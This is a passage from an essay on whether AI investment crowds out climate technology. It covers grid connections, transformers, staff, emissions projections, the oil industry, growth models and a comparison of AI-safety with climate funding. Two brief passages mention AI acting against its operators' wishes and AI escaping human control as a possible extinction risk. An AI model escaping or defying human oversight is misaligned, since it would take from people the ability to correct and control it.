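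New solar and wind farms fall in between. If developers lack customers, a technology company's contract lets them build a plant that would not otherwise exist. But if they have plenty of customers and too few grid connections, the contract may only divert the plant's output from another buyer, such as a steelmaker. Each situation probably exists in some parts of the United States.

Share prices suggest that the benefits are limited. The IEA compared the shares of AI and energy companies since the launch of ChatGPT and found that AI had not raised energy shares in general, because its demand for energy is still too small. The shares of companies that make turbines and electrical equipment, and of some nuclear companies, have become more closely tied to AI. The IEA estimates that data centres led to more than $100 billion of energy investment in 2025, about 3% of the world total, and some of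 that paid for gas plants.

### Staff

CTVC's *Inside the frenzied heart of the $11 trillion AI buildout* (2026), a first-person account of a large American data-centre conference, says "Me and all my climate friends are working on data centers now." The article says that many data-centre developers used to build renewables, and that almost every company in grid, climate or carbon technology seems to have turned to data centres. In July, the newsletter's list of climate jobs included an energy and climate policy post at CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI.

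Someone who develops solar farms can move easily to data centres, because both require finding land, getting permits, securing a grid connection and negotiating a power contract. The developer gives up very little expertise, unlike a machine-learning researcher who takes up battery chemistry.

But a show of hands at a data-centre industry conference is a poor measure of how many people have left renewables, because it could look the same whether 2% or 30% of renewables developers had changed industry. New federal rules on permits and subsidies have also made many American renewables projects riskier, so some developers might have left even without the AI boom. And a developer who now builds solar farms to supply data centres still works in clean energy.

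There is even less evidence about pay. If AI companies were hiring away scarce electricians and power engineers, wages for those jobs should rise fastest near new data centres, and nearby solar projects should finish late. Official statistics usually report wages by occupation and region, without separating electricians who wire data centres from those who wire solar farms. There also seems to be no regular count of people who move between the two industries. Energy companies told the IEA that a lack of digital skills was their biggest obstacle to using more AI. This could be because AI companies are outbidding them for programmers, but energy companies might have struggled to attract programmers anyway.

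### What would prove crowding out

Proving that AI takes resources from climate technology would require comparing what climate technology received with what it would have received without the AI boom. Totals can't show this, because interest rates, subsidies and car sales also changed in those years, and there was a war.

Start-up records could provide a better test. Researchers could compare companies working on the same technology according to whether their first backers were general funds or energy specialists. The IEA finds that 40% of American energy start-ups that raise a first round of funding raise a second within two years. Suppose that since the AI boom began, that share had fallen to 30% for companies with general backers and 37% for the others. Higher interest rates should have hurt both groups, so the difference of seven percentage points would be an estimate of AI's effect.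 The estimate would be too high if general funds had also reacted more strongly to interest rates.

Bans on data centres offer another test. New York paused large new projects in July 2026, so researchers could check whether solar farms there now get grid connections sooner, or hire electricians for less, than solar farms in similar states without a pause. The test would work less well for transformers, because manufacturers can ship them to Texas instead.

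The most useful evidence on equipment would be manufacturers' order books, showing who is buying, how long each customer waits and which projects are abandoned. Manufacturers have little reason to publish them. For power contracts, researchers would need to know whether each plant had another buyer, which developers rarely disclose.

A sharp fall in AI investment would provide the best evidence of whether AI competes with climate technology for resources. If large general funds then returned to energy start-ups and solar developers got their transformers sooner, AI had probably been crowding them out. If funding for reactors and geothermal wells disappeared at the same time, AI had been supporting those projects.

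## How to weigh AI against climate technology

Even if AI takes money from climate technology, that money might do more good in AI. Comparing the two is easier when it's clear what people mean by "AI", because they use the word in arguments about quite different choices.

### Three choices that people often confuse

AI capability is what AI systems can do, and companies raise it mainly by building bigger data centres and better models. AI safety is research and testing to keep those systems from causing serious harm, for example by acting against the wishes of the people who run them. Many other people apply existing AI, for instance to forecast demand on a power grid.

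| Choice | Who mostly decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability or climate technology | Technology companies and their investors, and governments through taxes, subsidies and permits | A scarce grid connection can go to a data centre or an electric steel plant |
| AI safety or climate work | Donors, research funders and people choosing a career | A foundation can spend $10 million on testing AI models or on geothermal research |
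| AI for the climate or AI for other uses | AI developers and their customers | A cloud company can rent processors to a battery laboratory or an advertising firm |

People often use evidence about one choice to settle another. For example, the energy a company saves with an AI thermostat is evidence that the thermostat is worth buying, but it isn't a reason for the world to build larger models, because the thermostat doesn't need one.

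The budgets are also largely separate. A foundation that moves $10 million from geothermal research to AI safety does not change how much Microsoft spends on data centres. And the energy industry has put little money into AI for its own use. IEA analysts writing in RiEnergia, an Italian energy publication, found that AI-focused companies had received only 2% of the money raised by energy start-ups.

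### What the next dollar is worth

To decide where to spend more, a funder needs to know the marginal value of each field, meaning the good the next dollar or worker would do there. The average value so far can be misleading, because the best opportunities may already have funding.

Suppose a government has 100 units to divide. It spends x on AI and y on climate technology, and the total benefit is

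3 ln x + 1 ln y.

The logarithms mean that each doubling of spending adds the same benefit, so returns diminish. The next unit is worth 3/x in AI and 1/y in climate technology. These are equal at the best split, which is 75 units for AI and 25 for climate technology. If the government were spending 90 and 10 instead, the next unit would do three times as much good in climate technology as in AI, even though AI has the larger weight.

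Now suppose the need for climate technology grows and its weight doubles to 2. The best split becomes 60 to 40, so 15 units should move. But people and equipment often lose value in a move, as researchers do when they change fields. If each unit loses 30% of its value, moving m units gives a benefit of

3 ln(75 − m) + 2 ln(25 + 0.7m),

which is highest when m is about 8.6. The 30% loss cuts the number of units worth moving by a little over 40%, and it cuts the benefit of moving them by about three quarters. If the loss were 50% or more, none should move.

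New money doesn't have this problem. If the budget grew by 10 units and all of them went to climate technology, it would no longer be worth moving any of the existing units. A government in this position should therefore start with new funds and new graduates, and only then try to retrain AI engineers.

The weights of 3, 1 and 2 are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. People who disagree about AI and the climate mostly disagree about these weights. Someone who thinks climate technology matters three times as much as AI would reverse the original split.

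### Eric Schmidt's bet

In October 2024 Schmidt said that the world would miss its climate goals anyway. "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it," he said, according to ITPro. A month earlier OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had listed "fixing the climate" among the possible triumphs of advanced AI (Elsayed-Ali, 2025).

The argument for AI is that it can speed up research on clean energy and cut waste everywhere else, and that this will save far more emissions than AI's own electricity use produces. Restricting AI would then delay the best hope of limiting warming.

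Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, replies that Schmidt has a large stake in AI companies, and asks whether AI is valuable enough to justify the gamble. Schmidt has since added to that stake by co-founding Bolt, which plans to build data centres and their power supply, starting with gas plants in West Texas and later adding renewables and perhaps nuclear power, according to Fortune (2026). His financial interest is a good reason to check his claim, but it doesn't make it false.

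A bigger problem is that governments don't have to choose between AI and limits on emissions. Data centres of all kinds cause about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year. A tax of $100 a tonne would cost them $18 billion a year, less than 3% of what the biggest technology firms were expected to invest in 2026. AI developers could pay the tax and continue their work, and they would have a reason to buy cleaner power.

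### Measured emissions and projected savings

The IEA's *AI and climate change* gives the figure of 180 million tonnes, which is about 0.5% of the world's emissions from burning fuel and leaves out backup generators. The figure is an estimate based on electricity that data centres used. Savings are harder to estimate, because a saving is the difference between what people emitted and what they would have emitted without AI.

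| What the figure covers | Gigatonnes a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from data centres' electricity today | 0.18 | Estimate from actual use |
| The same in 2035, IEA | About 0.35 | Projection |
| The same in 2035, Stern and colleagues | 0.4–1.6 | Projection |
| Savings from existing AI applications in 2035, IEA | 1.4 | Projection, if companies adopt them widely |
| Savings in power, food and cars in 2035, Stern and colleagues | 3.2–5.4 | Projection, with new discoveries |

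The savings the IEA projects come from modest improvements to ordinary activities. Better control of heating and cooling can save about 10% of a building's energy, and better routes and driving can save 5% to 10% of a vehicle's fuel. A quarter of the projected savings would cancel out the emissions the agency now expects from data centres in 2035. But the IEA warns that there is "no momentum" toward wide adoption, and that the total effect could be marginal.

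In *Green and intelligent*, Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) reach a much higher figure by estimating how AI might change what people buy. They rated alternatives to meat, petrol cars and fossil power on whether they were affordable, attractive and easy to get. Each of the three ratings had five levels, giving 125 combinations. They matched each combination to a market share, using the S-shaped curves that earlier technologies had followed, and then raised the ratings to represent AI's help.

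The result depends heavily on food. In the most optimistic case, AI finds proteins that make meat substitutes taste better and cost no more than meat, which raises the substitutes' market share to between 27% and 50%, instead of 8% to 14%. This accounts for up to 3 of the 5.4 gigatonnes. Another 1.8 gigatonnes come from using AI to get up to 20% more electricity from the same solar and wind capacity. That looks too high for solar power, because if a grid wastes 5% of its solar output, perfect forecasting can increase the amount delivered by only about 5%.

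Stern and colleagues say that they left out rebound effects, which occur when people respond to greater efficiency by using more. If cars become 10% more efficient and people drive 11% farther, the saving disappears. Self-driving cars could cause a rebound by drawing passengers away from trains. The literature review *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) found that only 31% of studies of AI's wider effects covered rebound.

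Companies' own claims have weaker support. *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026), an analysis for campaign groups, reports that the most prominent claims about AI's climate benefits were mostly about older, specialised AI. Only 26% of the claims cited published academic research, and 36% cited no evidence. Joshi found no case of a consumer chatbot or image generator producing a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions. Elsayed-Ali notes that Google and Microsoft promote AI as a tool for sustainability, yet their own emissions had risen by 48% and 29% by early 2025.

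Joshi's finding weakens the climate case for building larger models, because most of the savings claimed so far don't require them. It doesn't rule out that frontier models will help chemists find a much better battery, but that benefit is still hypothetical, and the IEA deliberately left such breakthroughs out of its 1.4-gigatonne figure.

### AI in the oil industry

Oil companies use AI too. When AI makes oil cheaper to produce, the price falls and people burn more of it. Will and Holly Alpine, who left Microsoft to campaign on this issue, estimated the effect with Nathan Geldner, an independent researcher, and Maksym Chepeliev of Purdue University. They used a model of the world economy and existing evidence on how much AI raises productivity in fossil fuels and in renewables.

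*AI's climate problem is worse than we thought* (Atkin, 2026) reports that researchers ran 64 scenarios. In a range of them, the extra emissions from oil and gas outweighed the benefits from renewables, according to Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026). Public Citizen, an American consumer group, puts the net increase in emissions at 0.47 to 1.8 gigatonnes a year, which would cancel between a third and all of the savings the IEA thinks possible.

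In 2019 Microsoft and ExxonMobil said their partnership could raise Exxon's output by up to 50,000 barrels a day. Burning that much oil releases about 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 4% of the emissions from all data centres. Total emissions would rise by less, because some of Exxon's oil would replace oil from other producers. The total for the whole industry depends on how much AI raises productivity, and campaigners' estimates of that deserve as much scrutiny as AI companies' estimates.

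### Economic growth and warming

AI's largest effect on the climate may come from making the world richer. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* adds AI to DICE-2023, a model of the economy and climate, and compares two futures. In one, AI affects growth about as much as earlier computers and the internet did, and warming in 2100 is 0.1°C higher than without AI. In the other, AI resembles a new industrial revolution. Output per person grows by 4.1% a year in 2100 instead of 1.8%, and warming reaches 4.2°C, which is 0.8°C higher than without AI.

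Both results assume that climate policy stays weak. To cancel its own emissions, AI would have to cut the carbon released per dollar of world output by about 28% in the first future and 90% in the second. Supporters of Schmidt's bet may find even 90% believable, since AI that could double the growth rate might also make clean power cheaper than coal everywhere. But nobody has yet observed such an effect.

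The world still gains overall in both futures, though climate damage takes away about a fifth of AI's economic gains in the first and a quarter in the second. With the best carbon tax, that loss is less than 4% in either. Cutting emissions also makes AI a better investment, because a hotter and poorer world would earn less from it. In the industrial-revolution future, the best level of AI investment in 2100 is 5.1% of output with weak climate policy and 12.7% if governments hold warming to 2°C.

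The same model produces something close to a real version of the invented weights. Under the best policy, the world in 2050 spends 16 cents on cutting emissions for each dollar it invests in AI if AI resembles earlier computers, and 3 cents if AI starts an industrial revolution. The ratio is lower in the second case because AI investment is so much larger, even though total spending on emissions cuts is also higher. So even within one model, the best ratio varies about fivefold depending on a guess about how much AI will do for the economy. The model also uses DICE's low damage estimates. If Bilal and Känzig's estimates are closer to the truth, climate damage would take away far more of the gains.

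Other work also suggests that AI's effect on economic growth matters for warming. If AI made the world economy 25% larger, warming in 2100 would be 3.6°C instead of 3.3°C, according to MIT Sloan (2026). The IEA expects a smaller effect in the near term, with AI-driven growth adding 1% to 4% to world energy demand in 2035. It expects energy policy and technology to matter much more.

### The case for putting the climate first

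People who put the climate first point out that warming is already happening and will last for centuries, while AI's help is uncertain and mostly in the future. Sterman and Turliuk (2026) call the gap between AI's emissions today and any later savings a "carbon debt". Even if AI eventually prevents as many emissions as it caused, the warming in between will have done irreversible damage. On this view, delaying AI by a year just means getting the same AI a year later.

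Data centres alone have added little warming so far. If they emit 0.35 gigatonnes a year for ten years, the 3.5-gigatonne total would warm the planet by less than 0.002°C, based on the UN climate panel's best estimate of about 0.45°C per 1,000 gigatonnes. MIT Sloan reports that Sterman expects about a tenth of a degree by 2100. Reaching that would take roughly 3 gigatonnes a year for the rest of the century, more than eight times the IEA's projection for 2035. The argument is stronger when it includes emissions from AI-driven growth.

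Delaying AI also has downsides. If AI would speed up medical research, some people would die waiting for a treatment. However, if advanced AI could do permanent damage, the point about irreversible harm also supports slowing AI and making it safer.

One advantage of climate technology over AI safety is its long record of results. The IEA's review of innovation describes evaluations that followed several US energy research programmes for decades, up to 2015. The benefits to the US economy, such as cheaper equipment and fuel savings, were at least three times the cost. Some research on geothermal energy, wind and efficient buildings returned several hundred dollars for each dollar spent. The IEA says the benefits have probably grown since, and that they don't include ideas that spread to other countries.

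These are average returns, though, and a few successes probably account for much of them. If one project received 1% of the budget and returned $300 for every dollar, the average would be three to one even if all the others returned nothing. Funders can't back only that project, because they don't know in advance which one it will be. The next dollar could do better or worse than the average, and the evaluators studied particular programmes in one country. Still, with a return of three to one, the benefits could be half the estimate and exceed the costs. No comparable figure exists for AI safety, and the profits of AI companies don't measure what society gains or loses.

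### Bill Gates's memo and its critics

Bill Gates, who co-founded Microsoft and has put billions of dollars into clean energy, wanted both the climate and poverty on the agenda but thought the balance was wrong. In October 2025, shortly before the UN climate summit in Brazil, Gates (2025), in *Three tough truths about climate*, argued that:

- climate change is serious but will not end civilisation
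- people's lives are a better measure of progress than temperature
- health and prosperity are the best protection against a warmer climate.

Gates's main evidence is about what people die of and what it costs to save them. Heat kills around 500,000 people a year, he writes, while poverty-related health problems kill about 8 million. Gavi, a fund that buys vaccines for poor countries, has spent $22 billion since 2000 and prevented 19 million deaths, or one for every $1,160. Its budget for the next five years is 25% smaller. Gates also cites a projection in which economic growth in poor countries cuts future deaths from climate change by more than half.

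The geographer Mike Hulme fully agreed in *'Three Tough Truths About Climate'*, but many climate scientists did not. Covering Climate Now's *The Bill Gates Memo* (2025) is a transcript of four of them discussing the memo a week later. Katharine Hayhoe called the idea of human extinction a straw man, since she had never seen a scientific paper predict that climate change would cause it this century. She also objected to treating climate change as one more bucket to fill after hunger and disease, calling it "the hole in every other bucket" because it makes both of them worse.

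Hayhoe is right that the problems overlap, but we can't use her bucket metaphor to decide where to spend the next dollar. If climate change undoes only a little of the progress on other problems, spending more on those problems directly may solve them sooner than spending on climate would. Farmers who can't afford food this year need seed and medicine before they need a cooler climate in 2070.

Zeke Hausfather of the research group Berkeley Earth had a better objection, which was that cutting spending on clean energy would not send more money to vaccines. Most of the roughly $2 trillion a year that the world spends on clean energy goes to building it in middle-income countries. He accepted that in the poorest countries, some money for cutting emissions might do more good if spent on adaptation or disease control. Kim Cobb added that burning fossil fuels harms health everywhere, which strengthens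 the case for clean energy even if temperature is the wrong measure. In *How to Measure Climate Progress*, the economist Gernot Wagner likewise describes leaving fossil fuels as the best route to prosperity.

Gates's argument therefore works best inside a single budget, such as foreign aid. Even there, the $1,160 per life is an average, and saving the next life may cost more because the next child to vaccinate may live much farther from a clinic. The memo also gives little support for moving money from climate technology to AI. Gates praises AI for speeding up research and advising farmers, but he says he is putting more of his own money into clean technology.

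### The case for AI safety

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, compares problems by their scale, how neglected they are and how easy they are to solve. It ranks the risks from advanced AI above climate change. It thinks climate change is very unlikely to cause human extinction, but AI that escapes human control might. Far fewer people work on preventing this than on climate change.

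Because returns diminish, an extra dollar does more good in a neglected field, other things being equal. If benefits grow with the logarithm of spending, the value of the next dollar is the field's importance divided by its current spending. Energy research gets roughly $240 billion a year from governments, companies and venture investors. If AI safety gets $1 billion a year, the next dollar would do more good there as long as AI safety is more than about 1/240 as important as energy research.

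The formula can overvalue neglected fields because it makes the first dollar in an empty one almost infinitely valuable, even if nobody knows what to do with it. Money for AI safety helps only if researchers have promising ideas to test. It is hard to tell afterwards whether their work made a catastrophe less likely, whereas engineers can measure how much power a wind farm produces. Some safety research also makes AI more useful to customers, so it may speed up the development of more capable AI.

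The probability of a catastrophe matters even more. A 1% chance of human extinction means 80 million expected deaths among people alive today, which would make AI safety an urgent cause even without counting future generations. If the chance is one in 100,000, the figure is 80,000, less than two months of heat deaths by Gates's numbers. People who give great weight to the billions who might live later may still put AI safety first at such low odds. Others doubt that anyone can estimate such small chances well enough to base a budget on them.

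The better choice also depends on a person's skills. A machine-learning researcher could probably do more for AI safety than for battery chemistry, while a chemist would usually do better to stay in chemistry. It makes sense for donors to split their money between the two fields if they are unsure how to weigh them and both have diminishing returns.

### How a war or a climate disaster should change the split

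A deadly flood immediately makes flood defences and repairs more valuable. But if engineers already expected a flood like that every 20 years or so, it isn't new evidence about warming, and the value of cutting a tonne of emissions stays the same. To justify doubling the weight it gives clean technology, a government would need new evidence, such as an ice sheet melting much faster than scientists had predicted. The aftermath of a flood might still be a good time to act, because voters who previously refused to pay for clean energy may now agree to it.

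A war over Taiwan would change the split even if every weight stayed the same. In the original example, AI has 75 units and climate technology has 25. If a chip shortage meant that AI could use only 40 of its 75 units, the other 35 would do no good there, so all of them should move to climate technology, even if they lost 30% of their value in the move.

Climate technology might not be able to use the spare money and engineers. China makes most of the world's solar panels and batteries, and the war could stop its exports along with Taiwan's. Some of the money could instead pay for chip plants outside Taiwan. The engineers could work on grid software or on AI safety, some of which needs fewer chips than training new models. Safety work would also become more urgent if governments treated AI as a weapon and skipped tests to win.

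How long the war lasts matters too. An AI researcher who moves to battery chemistry during a short blockade may lose time learning the new field and again on returning to AI. If the blockade lasted a few months, it would be better to keep specialised teams together and shift only money and generalists. If the fabs were gone for years, retraining specialists would make more sense.

Funding for clean power does more good during an oil or gas crisis, even if nobody's view of the climate has changed, because everyone, including AI developers, gains from domestic energy.

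### Measures that help both fields

Some measures are worthwhile however people weigh AI against climate technology, because they relieve a shortage that both fields face. The clearest example is the shortage of grid connections. The IEA suggests that grid operators connect data centres sooner if the owners agree to use less power when the grid is under strain. A data centre that shut down completely for 50 hours a year would lose less than 0.6% of its computing time, and in return it might open a year earlier. The grid would need fewer new power plants for its busiest hours, and grid operators could spend more on connecting wind and solar farms.

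Better access to data would help companies that apply AI to energy. Policies requiring open electricity data cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption, and many power companies worry about the privacy and cyberattack risks of sharing data. Operators could share data on equipment failures without revealing what individual customers use.

More efficient AI also helps limit emissions, but only partly. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but a task for an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. A carbon tax would still give companies some incentive to limit total emissions as developers add new uses. It would also apply to the oil that AI helps companies find, which efficiency standards for data centres would not cover.

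Governments can protect early climate research without taking anything from AI companies. The IEA recommends that public funders step in temporarily when private investors move to AI. Matching all the venture capital that energy start-ups raised in 2025 would cost $27 billion a year, which is small compared with AI investment.

A reserve of spare transformers would be useful after storms or missile strikes, since both can destroy substations and replacements are already scarce. Governments would have to build the reserve slowly, or their orders would make data centres and wind farms wait longer for transformers.
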